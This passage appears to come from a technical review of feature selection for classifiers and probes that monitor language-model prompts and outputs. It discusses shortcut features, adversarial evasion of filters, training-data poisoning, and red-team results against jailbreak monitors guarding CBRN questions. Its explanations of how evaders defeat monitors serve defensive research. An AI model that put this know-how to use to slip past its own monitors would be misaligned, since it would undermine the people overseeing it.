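The counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. A retention threshold of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts, and a threshold of 0.7 gives 28. Of the 14 shortcuts, 11 pass if the required firing ratio is 1 instead of 1.5, and only one passes if it is 2.

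A useful feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool results, a feature that detects these attacks may lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Conversely, if two datasets share a template, a feature that detects the template can have high retention because it may keep its weight when either dataset is left out.

On average, the stable features had higher information gain than the shortcuts (0.048 compared with 0.020). A filter would therefore tend to rank stable features higher, but it would not remove all the shortcuts.

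Fomin also uses retention to explain individual flags by multiplying each feature's contribution to the score by its retention. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. Fomin did not test whether people found the new lists more accurate or useful.

### Removing shortcuts after finding them

When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcut features and retrained the classifier, the average AUC on the held-out mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry the same signal. The SAE has 131,072 features, so if one e-mail feature is deleted, the classifier can use another. The same redundancy makes it safe to drop a useful feature.

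Another possible explanation is that these features contributed little to the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they caused it. The average also leaves out the single-class datasets, which have no AUC of their own.

Fomin then tried removing dataset information from the activations themselves:

1. Train a classifier to recognise which of the 17 datasets a prompt came from.
2. Find the 16 directions in the activations that matter most to this classifier.
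3. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along those directions.
4. Retrain the safety probe on the projected activations and test it on held-out datasets.

In a version with all 18 datasets, a classifier identified the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time with raw activations and 96.6% with SAE features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. But removing the 16 directions lowered the safety probe's average held-out accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points on average.

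This suggests that the directions that identify datasets overlap with those that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The safety probe's weights also support this, with 9.2% of the weight vector lying in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets than it did on average, rising by 21.4 points on one dataset of e-mail attacks and falling by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks through tool results.

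Some overlap was inevitable, though, because a classifier can distinguish an all-malicious dataset from an all-harmless one partly by recognising malicious content. The overlap may therefore come more from the choice of datasets than from how the model represents harm. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because they probably account for much less of the variation between prompts. Removing 16 high-variance directions that don't identify datasets would be a better test.

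Other corrections had little effect. Giving more weight to small datasets or rare attack types lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Training the probe against a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results varied between runs. Deleting 22 shortcut SAE features gave the largest gain, 0.7 points, but on a different model, Gemma-3-27B.

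### Penalising unintended features during training

A builder can delete unwanted features and also discourage the classifier from using anything similar. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, did this for a logistic regression on activations from Mistral-7B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, then had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the ten pieces of text that activated it most and judge whether it was relevant to the task. For toxic chat, the unwanted features included one that fired on the word "According" and one for questions about repairing things with glue.

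Wu and colleagues subtracted the unintended features from the activations and then trained the classifier to

minimise over w: C(w) + β Σ |w·uⱼ|,

where C(w) is the usual loss, uⱼ is the direction of unintended feature j, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary L1 penalty discourages every weight, while this one discourages weights that point along an unintended direction. It also affects near-copies that GPT-4o-mini failed to identify. If a near-copy has a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to uⱼ, a weight vector of length 1 along the near-copy adds 0.9β to the objective.

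For the toxic-chat test, Wu and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations from one project and tested it on 2,853 real user queries from a different source. The harmless training conversations came from the project's helpfulness subset and the harmful ones from its red-team subset. Like Fomin's probes, the classifier read users' queries on this task, not the model's outputs.

| Method | Reported F-measure on toxic chat |
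|---|---|
| Ordinary training with early stopping | 40.99% |
| Subtracting unintended features, no penalty | 40.78% |
| Best general-purpose regularisation | 44.79% |
| Subtracting unintended features, with penalty | 50.38% |

Subtracting the features without a penalty did not help, which agrees with Fomin's result for deleting shortcuts. The improvement came from the penalty, presumably because it also limited the use of features that carry the same signal.

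The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the reported figures don't fit together. Wu and colleagues report 75.62% accuracy for the penalised classifier, but only 7.33% of the test queries are toxic. At that accuracy, even a classifier that caught every toxic query would have an F-measure of only 37.5% for the toxic class. The higher accuracy is not good evidence of improvement either, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 92.67% of the time.

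The method also depends on recognising an unintended feature from its description. That should be possible for a feature that represents the word "According", but a feature can look relevant to safety and still have its weight only because of one dataset. A builder could use the retention score to help find such features and then penalise their directions. Neither study tested this combination.

### Changing the data and the test

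The harmless examples used to set a threshold can cause the same kind of error as those used for training. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts from Dolly to set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. Linear probes on four models then had false positive rates of 12% to 20% on harmless prompts from real users. Dolly had also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless training examples, which probably led the probes to score its other prompts as unusually safe.

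Setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false positive rate to 3–5%, but the average share of jailbreaks caught fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, the average share caught was only 19–42%. These tests covered only prompts.

Adding examples of a missing attack type to a detector's reference data can improve detection of that type but worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on a detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with examples of a jailbreak type that the detector often missed. On Llama-3, detection of that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of 11 other types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the added type fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2%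 to 9.5%.

Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted prompts among the malicious reference prompts for the same detector on Llama-2. Across 50 random choices of reference prompts, the AUC for one jailbreak type was higher when more of these three were included. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered that AUC, so part of the detector's apparent ability to recognise the attack came from formatting.

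A more direct remedy is to collect safe and unsafe outputs from the same sources, in similar proportions and with the same formatting. The source is then a weak predictor of the label, so a selection method is less likely to choose features that identify the source. Having both classes in each source is not enough if the proportions differ between sources. In Fomin's data, 30% of SafeGuard prompts were malicious, compared with 91% of WildJailbreak prompts, so recognising the source still helped predict the label.

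A builder can use leave-one-dataset-out testing to choose features as well as to measure the finished classifier. In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on held-out datasets was 71.6% with layer 19 and 82.3% with layer 27, so middle layers are not always the best choice for new sources. But choosing a layer by its held-out results causes selection bias. Fomin chose the layers for the four-model comparison this way, so those held-out AUCs may be slightly too high. A fair final test needs at least one more dataset that the builder has not used for any choice.

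## Feature selection when someone tries to evade the classifier

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how a monitor handles text from an unfamiliar source, but that text wasn't written to evade the monitor. Someone who alters an unsafe output to get it past the monitor looks for the features that are easiest to change. Dropping features can therefore make evasion much easier, even when it doesn't affect the monitor's performance on unaltered text.

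### Evasion as a smallest-change problem

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2016, treat evasion as a search for the smallest change that works. Let g(x) be the classifier's score minus its threshold, so that the classifier passes x when g(x) is negative, and let c(x′, x) be the cost of turning x into x′. The evader's problem is to

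minimise over x′: c(x′, x), subject to g(x′) < 0.

If x* is the solution for an unsafe output x, the hardness of evasion S is the average of c(x*, x) over all unsafe outputs. (S no longer stands for the covariance matrix.) For yes-no features, c(x*, x) is usually the number of features changed.

Suppose ten yes-no features are perfectly correlated, so that every unsafe output has all ten and every safe output has none. If a rule flags outputs with at least half of the features, an evader has to remove six, leaving four. If the builder keeps only two features and the same rule, decisions on unaltered text stay the same, but the evader has to remove only two. Dropping the eight features that were redundant on the training distribution therefore cuts the hardness of evasion from six to two.

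The threshold matters as much as the number of features. With ten features, a rule that flags an output if any one is present has a hardness of ten, while a rule that requires all ten has a hardness of one. Both rules make the same decisions on unaltered text in this example, but in real traffic, safe outputs would sometimes contain one or two of the features, so the first rule would cause more false alarms.

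Counting features in this way can overstate how hard the classifier is to evade. If all ten features are words in one stock phrase, a single rewording can remove them all, and the extra eight add nothing. The next table gives the fewest rewordings an evader needs if the features fall into equal groups, each rewording removes one whole group, and the rule flags outputs with at least half of the features.

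| Features | Groups that change together | Rewordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two features from separate groups are harder to evade than ten from the same group, because the monitor's protection depends on the number of independent ways in which an evader must defeat it. The builder can't find this number from the training data, because the features are perfectly correlated there. To estimate it, the builder has to reword unsafe outputs and see which features change together. Research on ensembles, which combine several classifiers, uses a similar idea. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes an earlier defence that explicitly encourages the members of an ensemble to make different predictions.

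Hardness of evasion also assumes that the evader knows the rule. Someone who doesn't might paraphrase the text blindly. If a paraphrase removes each feature independently with 20% probability, it gets past the ten-feature rule 0.6% of the time and past the two-feature rule 4% of the time. At 50%, the figures are 38% and 25%, so the two-feature rule does better. On average, five of the ten features then survive, which is the number the ten-feature rule requires.

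### Substituting equivalent features

Counting changed words overstates the evader's work when the evader can substitute a word with the same meaning. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) give each feature a class of equivalents, such as synonyms or words that differ by a few letters. Their cost function adds nothing when the evader replaces a word with an equivalent that was not in the original text.

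Reduced feature sets are especially vulnerable to such substitutions. Suppose "fumes" appears in 40% of unsafe outputs and "vapour" in 4%, and each appears in 1% of safe ones. A feature filter ranks "vapour" far below "fumes", and dropping it barely reduces performance on unaltered text. But if evaders start writing "vapour" instead of "fumes", the monitor no longer has a feature for the new word, whereas a classifier trained on both words could have given "vapour" some weight.

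Li and Vorobeychik tested the effect on two e-mail collections and a set of internet advertisements, with four kinds of classifier. They ranked features by the rate difference and kept between 5 and 1,000 of them. They simulated evaders who could try only a limited number of altered messages and who gave up if evasion required too much change. The number of features that gave each classifier its lowest error tended to be higher with evaders than without them, whether or not substitutions counted as changes. Substitutions could also increase the error considerably, especially when each word had many equivalents.

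One proposed remedy is to replace each group of interchangeable words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. This shortens the feature vector without ignoring any of the words, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how easy a monitor is to evade. Selecting "fumes" and combining "fumes" with "vapour" both leave one feature, but only the combined feature still registers when someone replaces "fumes" with "vapour". On one of the e-mail collections, this method often had lower error than two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but on the other it did relatively poorly. Combining words can also increase false alarms if some of them have harmless uses.

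Their other method, which trains a linear classifier against simulated evaders with an L1 penalty, had the lowest error in every case they evaluated. When they let the simulated evaders try more messages, the classifier kept more nonzero weights. The L1 penalty still favoured a small set of features, but the evaders increased the classifier's loss when it used few features.

That method works only for linear classifiers and is slow on large problems. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) therefore propose repeated retraining, which works with any classifier. The builder simulates evasion by finding altered versions of unsafe examples that the classifier fails to flag, adds them to the training set labeled "unsafe", and retrains. This repeats until the simulation produces no new examples. In their experiments, retraining usually took 5 to 20 rounds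 and did nearly as well as the slower method.

Retraining can't fix a feature set that is too small. Suppose a classifier uses ten perfectly correlated features, and someone alters an unsafe output so that it has only four of them. The altered output still differs from every safe output, so a retrained classifier can learn to flag it. But if the classifier uses only two features and the alteration removes both, the output has the same feature vector as a safe output, and a retrained classifier can't tell them apart.

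### People editing text against a filter

Simulated evaders may not behave like people. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to edit spam and phishing e-mails so that a filter would pass them. The participants completed 482 tasks, each with up to 20 submissions. After each submission, they learned whether the filter had caught it. If it hadn't, they received a score based on how close the text was to the original, and closer texts earned higher scores and more money.

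The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used the presence or absence of 500 words, which the researchers had selected by the rate difference. It was about 91% accurate on unaltered e-mails. The ten e-mails differed in feature density, the fraction of an e-mail's words that the filter used as features, and participants scored lower on e-mails with higher density. In a regression on individual submissions, the coefficient for density was 7.85 (standard error 1.11), so an increase of 10 percentage points in density would multiply the odds of being caught by about 2.2.

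Ke and colleagues conclude that feature reduction can make evasion easier, but their experiment supports this only indirectly. Every participant faced a filter with the same 500 words, so the experiment did not compare feature sets of different sizes. Density varied only because the e-mails differed, and other differences between them may have affected how hard the task was. There were only ten e-mails, so the large number of submissions makes the result look more certain than it is. A better experiment would give people the same e-mails and vary the number of words in the filter.

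Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of all edits, and changes of one or two characters for more than 45%. Some of the character changes were probably incidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character changes produced strings that are not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. Counts of character sequences might therefore have been harder to evade than the filter's word counts. People made these edits by hand in 2016. Language models can now rewrite whole passages, so synonyms and paraphrases may be much more common in current attempts.

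In half of the experimental conditions, the filter reversed 10% of its decisions at random. This made it harder for participants to learn what the filter responded to, and their average score fell from 26.9 to 20.3. A monitor for rare unsafe outputs could not use this much noise, because it would then flag about 10% of safe outputs.

### A wrapper that includes hardness of evasion

Zhang and colleagues add hardness of evasion to the measure that a wrapper uses to compare feature subsets. For a subset θ of a given size, the wrapper tries to maximise

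G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G is performance on unaltered data, S is the hardness of evasion, and λ sets the importance of S. In their experiments, G is accuracy. The search is ordinary forward selection or backward elimination with two additions. For each candidate subset, the builder also estimates S, by simulating evasion of the trained classifier. In each round, the builder then divides λ by the largest S found in that round, because S tends to depend on the number of features.

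They choose the largest λ that lowers the true positive rate on unaltered data by at most 1%, measured at a false positive rate of 1%. Without this limit, the wrapper could select much less accurate subsets. With λ = 0.5, for example, a subset whose hardness is 10% below the highest in its round must be 5 percentage points more accurate to be selected.

They tested the method on spam e-mails and on PDF files containing malware.

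| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Full data set | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam e-mails | 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files |
| Starting features | 500 words, present or absent | Counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure |
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary |
| Search | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Examples per run | 2,500 for training, 2,500 for testing | 500 for training, 500 for testing |
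| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Largest change tested | 20 words added or removed | 50 keywords added, none removed |

They measured the share of malicious examples each classifier caught at a false positive rate of 1% as the changes became larger. The simulated evader knew the classifier exactly in one version of the test and had to work from a substitute trained on separate data in the other.

On unaltered spam, an ordinary wrapper sometimes caught slightly more than the new one. The difference was not statistically significant, but five runs are too few to rule out a small loss. On altered spam, the new wrapper caught significantly more at every size of change and in both versions of the test. It delayed evasion but did not prevent it. An evader who knew which features the wrapper had selected could get past the real classifier almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even with access only to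 a substitute classifier.

The malware results were weaker. The new wrapper caught more altered files in most cases, but the results varied much more between runs, perhaps because the training sets were smaller and the classifier's decision boundary was curved. When the evader knew the classifier exactly, few differences were significant. When the evader relied on a substitute classifier, the improvement was significant for subsets of 23, 46 and 68 features, except when the evader added at most three keywords.

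In the spam test, an ordinary filter had already used information gain to reduce more than 20,000 words to 500, so the wrapper could not recover a discarded word even if that word would have made evasion harder. The measure of evasion effort also counted every changed word equally, so the result doesn't show how well the selected words would resist substitutions that take the attacker no effort.

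Simulating evasion for every candidate subset takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether a simpler measure could replace it. Weight evenness measures how equally a linear classifier spreads its weights over d features. If F(k) is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights, evenness is

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(d)].

Evenness is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 0 if only one is nonzero. Earlier researchers had expected even weights to make evasion harder, since no single feature would then matter much. But across 200 linear classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest that this is because evenness doesn't take the data into account. It doesn't take the threshold into account either. The ten-feature rules that require one, five or all ten features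 have identical weights and an evenness of 1, but their hardness is ten, six and one respectively.

More recent work has extended the idea to groups of classifiers. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method that selects several feature sets to resist evasion, trains a classifier on each, and combines the classifiers at random during use. The reported improvements are for spam, malware and handwritten digits, so they don't show how well security-aware selection works on AI outputs. The paper also notes that such studies mostly develop specialised defences, so the effect of ordinary feature reduction is less well understood.

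### How the assumed cost of changes decides the answer

Other researchers have concluded that selecting fewer features helps. Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, distinguish sparse changes, which alter a few features, from dense changes, which may alter all of them. They argue that an L1 penalty is the best defence against sparse changes. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, repeat this conclusion.

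According to Bao and colleagues, the 2014 experiments showed that accuracy fell more gradually with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty as the changes became stronger. But the simulated evader chose features to change at random, and with an L1 penalty, many random changes have no effect because they fall on features with zero weight. Someone who knew the weights would avoid those features, so the experiments provide little evidence about the smallest change that would evade the classifier.

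For a linear classifier, the effect of selection on this smallest change can be calculated exactly. Suppose an unsafe output has a score s above the threshold, and the evader can change each feature by any amount. The smallest sufficient change depends on how the cost is measured:

- If the cost is the total of the changes to all features (the L1 norm), it is s divided by the largest absolute weight. The evader changes only the feature with that weight.
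- If the cost is the ordinary length of the change (the L2 norm), it is s/‖w‖, as in the discussion of PCA.
- If the cost is the largest change to any one feature (the L∞ norm), it is s divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The evader changes every feature by the same amount.

The next table compares three classifiers with s = 1. In the second row, the four features are identical, so the classifier gives the same scores as the one-feature classifier on unaltered data. In the third row, three features are irrelevant but have small weights because of overfitting. These features average zero, so they don't change the average score.

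| Features used | Weights | Total change | Length of change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One useful feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four copies of it | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One useful and three irrelevant | 1, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Dropping three of the four copies makes evasion four times as easy when measured by the total change needed, but no easier when measured by the largest single change. Dropping the irrelevant features doesn't affect the total change needed, but it makes evasion harder by the other two measures. An L1 penalty may drop both kinds of feature, so its effect on security depends on which features it drops and which measure is used.

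*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses a general result from earlier research. Under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand the worst input changes within a fixed budget is equivalent to ordinary training with a particular penalty on the weights. If the budget limits the total change across features, the equivalent penalty is on the largest weight, which pushes the weights to be even. If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty is L2. An L1 penalty corresponds to a limit on the largest change to any one feature, which allows many features to change at once. This contradicts the conclusion of Wang, Liu and Chawla.

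Demontis and colleagues tested the theory against sparse changes in two tasks, detecting spam with 200 words as features and detecting PDF malware. In both, the classifier with a penalty on the largest weight lost performance most gradually as the number of changed features grew. Combining this penalty with an L1 penalty removed many features while keeping a reasonable level of security. In an example with a handwritten digit, the penalty on the largest weight worked better against sparse changes, while the L2 penalty and elastic net worked better against dense ones.

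This result is consistent with the near-zero correlation for evenness. The effect of a penalty on the largest weight also depends on the training data and the threshold, whereas evenness describes only the finished classifier's weights.

In 2018, Bao and colleagues measured the change needed for evasion in all three ways, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty on handwritten digits, ransomware and PDF malware. On the digits, evading the classifier that used all 784 pixels took three times as much total change as evading one that used 10. The length of the change was about the same for all but the smallest classifier. The largest change to any single pixel was ten times as large with 10 pixels as with 784. Selection therefore made evasion easier as measured by total change and much harder as measured by the largest single change, which is consistent with the table if the penalty removed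 both useful copies and irrelevant pixels.

They still conclude that feature selection improves security, because they adjust for the number of features. They divide the total change by the number of features, and the length of the change by the square root of that number. In the example with ten correlated features, an evader changes 6 of the 10, or 60%, while with two features the evader changes both, or 100%. By this measure the smaller set is more secure, although evading it takes a third as many changes.

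The argument for the adjustment is that a larger relative change should be easier to detect as unusual. In the paper's tests, altered examples differed more from natural ones when the classifier used fewer features. But this helps only if another detector checks for unusual inputs, and a larger relative change doesn't always look unusual. In the ten-feature example, an output with exactly four features is unlike anything in the training data, whereas an output with neither of the two selected features looks exactly like a safe one.

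Selection also reduced accuracy. Keeping only 10 pixels made the average of the three adjusted measures about five times as high as with all the pixels, but lowered accuracy by about 4.5%. On PDF malware, keeping 10 features raised the average by about 70% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3%. None of the three data sets consisted of ordinary text.

For a monitor based on word counts, the number of changed words usually approximates the evader's effort better than the largest change to any one count. That favours keeping useful features that overlap and spreading the weight over them. For a probe, changing one word can alter thousands of numbers in an activation, so changing many of those numbers may take no more effort than changing a few. The spam results may not hold for probes, so a builder would need to test them there before relying on them.

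### Changes that an evader can't make

How hard it is to evade a classifier also depends on which changes the evader can make. In the malware test, removing a keyword could corrupt the file, so Zhang and colleagues allowed the evader only to add keywords. Their wrapper then mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files. An evader can't hide these by adding more keywords, but can easily add ones typical of legitimate files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a filter could prefer features with low values in the legitimate class, which would avoid the need to simulate evasion.

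For a monitor, this would mean relying on features that an unsafe output must have to be useful, and lowering the score little or not at all for signs of safety. If no feature can lower the score, adding harmless text to a reply can't help it pass. But the monitor would then be more likely to wrongly flag the warning about bleach and ammonia, which shares its hazard words with dangerous replies. Features that identify a warning reduce these false alarms, but an evader may be able to imitate them.

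*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) also found that robustness depends on which changes an evader can make. It calculated the minimum cost of evading classifiers with different feature sets. Successful evasions relied mostly on a few features that were easy to change and strongly influenced the score. With only surface features, the median cost was 1. A set that emphasised the infrastructure behind a website did better, mainly because some changes were impossible, not because every change cost more. That set still contained one feature that was easy to change, which describes the site's security certificate. Where an evader could still improve this feature, the median cost of successful evasion was between 1 and 2.

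One feature that is easy to alter can therefore undo the benefit of several that are hard to alter. The average effort needed for evasion can hide this, and it is undefined when some evasions are impossible. The phishing study also reports the share of cases in which no evasion was possible within a budget of 18. Someone building a monitor could similarly use the median effort and the share of unsafe outputs for which no alteration succeeded.

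For text embeddings and activations, it is much harder to know which changes are possible. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) points out that two texts with the same meaning can have dissimilar feature vectors, and that an altered vector may not correspond to any text. It trains a detector using two stand-ins for evasion, small changes to the embedding and language-model paraphrases of the malicious text. Changes to the embedding only crudely approximate rewording, but the paper hypothesizes that they still provide a useful training signal.

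Such changes are less suitable for choosing between feature sets, because their size doesn't reliably show how hard the rewriting would be. A more direct test is to collect paraphrases that keep the unsafe content, run every candidate monitor on them, and compare how many each one flags at the same false positive rate.

### Contaminated training data

An evader might also influence which features the builder selects if training data come from outside, for instance when a company retrains a classifier on examples that users have submitted or labelled. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied this risk on PDF malware in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*. Carefully constructed examples making up less than 5% of the training data were enough to make the lasso's choice of features almost random.

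Contamination can make a classifier less accurate, but Xiao and colleagues also describe an attacker who uses it to get the builder to select features that are easy to change later. The finished monitor might then work well on ordinary test data and still be easy to evade.

The danger depends on what the person contaminating the data knows. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some feature selection problems, the lasso is very likely to resist contamination chosen without seeing the training data, but is highly vulnerable to someone who has seen it. In the proof, one unselected feature is so close to being selected that adding a few examples gets it selected. This feature varies from one data set to another, so an outsider can't easily guess it. Keeping the training data private would help in such a case. A builder can also use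 stability selection to look for unstable features, and repeat the selection without the examples that came from outside.

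## Inputs for monitoring adversarially generated model text

The spam experiments measured how hard evasion was by the number of words an evader had to change. Zhang and colleagues consider this count meaningful for spam, where senders disguise or insert individual words. The count is a poor measure of effort when a language model writes the text.

The same meaning can be worded fluently in many ways. If a reply has 20 places where any of three phrases would fit, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) versions of it that give the same instructions. A monitor's training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

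A language model can also rephrase a whole reply in one request, so changing 150 words takes about as much effort as changing five. Effort is therefore better measured in attempts than in words. If a monitor catches 90% of rewrites and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts gets through 88% of the time. If it catches 99%, an evader needs 69 attempts for an even chance. But the monitor flags each failed attempt, so a company may be able to suspend the account before one succeeds.

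Some disguises also make the reply less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but only 32.3% and 49% under two disguises of the kind that had defeated an earlier monitor. The large gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

### From features back to text

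An evader can remove a word feature by deleting or replacing the word, but activations offer no such direct control.

Suppose a linear probe gives an activation x a score g(x) above its threshold. The nearest point that brings the score down to the threshold is

x′ = x − g(x) w / ‖w‖²,

where w holds the probe's weights. But the evader has to submit text, not an activation, and so needs a text whose activation is x′ or some other point that the probe passes. Zhang and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The calculation gives the best feature vector for the evader, and someone still has to work backwards from it to a real example.

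There may be no text that produces the activation x′. To reach it, the evader would have to shift thousands of numbers by particular amounts. The evader can't adjust these numbers one at a time, because replacing a word changes the activation at that word and generally at every later token.

The distance from x to x′ is the least the activation must move, but it doesn't measure how much of the text must be rewritten to move it that far. Suppose the distance is 2 units. Replacing one word might move the activation 10 units at right angles to w and leave the score unchanged, while replacing a different word might move it 3 units directly against w, enough for the text to evade the probe.

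Zhang and colleagues suggest a practical workaround. The builder lists changes that someone could make to real examples, applies them, and then measures the features, so every successful evasion is an actual text. A real evader may know changes that are not on the list, so the measured hardness is an upper limit on the true hardness.

A rewrite can also remove the harm, and the monitor should then pass it. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attack prompts, they used another automated check to confirm that the responses were still harmful. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as a response from a model without safeguards. A stricter or looser rule would change the measured evasion rate even with the same monitor.

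### Choosing which text the monitor reads

The builder of a monitor first decides which text to compute features from. The monitor could read only the reply, the prompt and the reply, or both of these plus the reasoning that the model writes before it replies. This choice is feature selection on a large scale, because leaving out a field discards every feature that the builder could have computed from it.

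Leaving a field out of the input can make the label unpredictable. In the exclusive-or example, no classifier could reliably label the reply "Yes" without the question, however much training data it had.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether it helps to read the prompt and reply together. They replaced their earlier system's two classifiers, one that read only the prompt and one that read only the reply, with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in its input. They built it from an ordinary prompt classifier, without extra training for the new task.

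Human testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They used similar tests for two later versions, which add a first stage that uses less compute.

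| Monitor | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computation | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

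Reading the exchange as a whole roughly halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusals, and used 50% more computation. But the counts are small. If the first two monitors were equally easy to defeat, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read replies than the old system did, and it protected a different version of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the version made much difference. The experiment supports adding the prompt, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

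Giving the monitor more text has disadvantages too. The user writes the prompt, so a monitor that reads it takes in more text that an evader controls. Longer inputs also take more compute to process and make a dangerous passage easier to hide among harmless text.

### A probe and a text classifier together

The last version in the table is the two-stage monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a linear probe as the first stage and a text classifier as the second. For exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier, the system computes

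final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are taken before the squeezing function σ is applied, so they can be any positive or negative number. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier still gives −2, the final score is −0.35. With a threshold of zero, the system would flag the first exchange and pass the second, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score.

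Labels that cover a whole exchange cause a problem when training a probe to judge unfinished replies. If two exchanges begin identically but only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each token's training loss by exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ is a constant. Tokens with strongly negative scores then count for little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. The weighting also penalises confident false alarms heavily, which is appropriate when a single flag stops a reply.

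On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe was nearly as good at stopping attacks as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores stopped more attacks than either monitor alone, and more than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly favours every combination. For the probe and Haiku classifier, equal weights were close to the best, so this probably made little difference.

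The finished system needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no single attack that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Such an attack may still exist. Experts outside the test programme found attacks of this kind on the version with two text classifiers, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

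### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes on shorter prompts than the probes would handle in use, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long prompts made mostly of computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attack prompts combined code with a harmful request.

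An attention probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt even if it scores every token correctly. Suppose the request has 200 tokens, each with about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of a harmless token. The request gets 94% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt but only 3% in a 900,000-token prompt. If the request's tokens score 4 and the others −1, the probe's score falls from 3.7 to −0.8.

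Their MultiMax design avoids this dilution. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, scores the result in several ways, and adds up the highest score from each way across all tokens. Harmless text can still raise a maximum by accident, though it can't lower one. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a 2,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.2% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

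The rolling attention probe is a compromise that combines attention weights with the maximum of rolling means over ten-token windows, so one stray token has less influence than in MultiMax.

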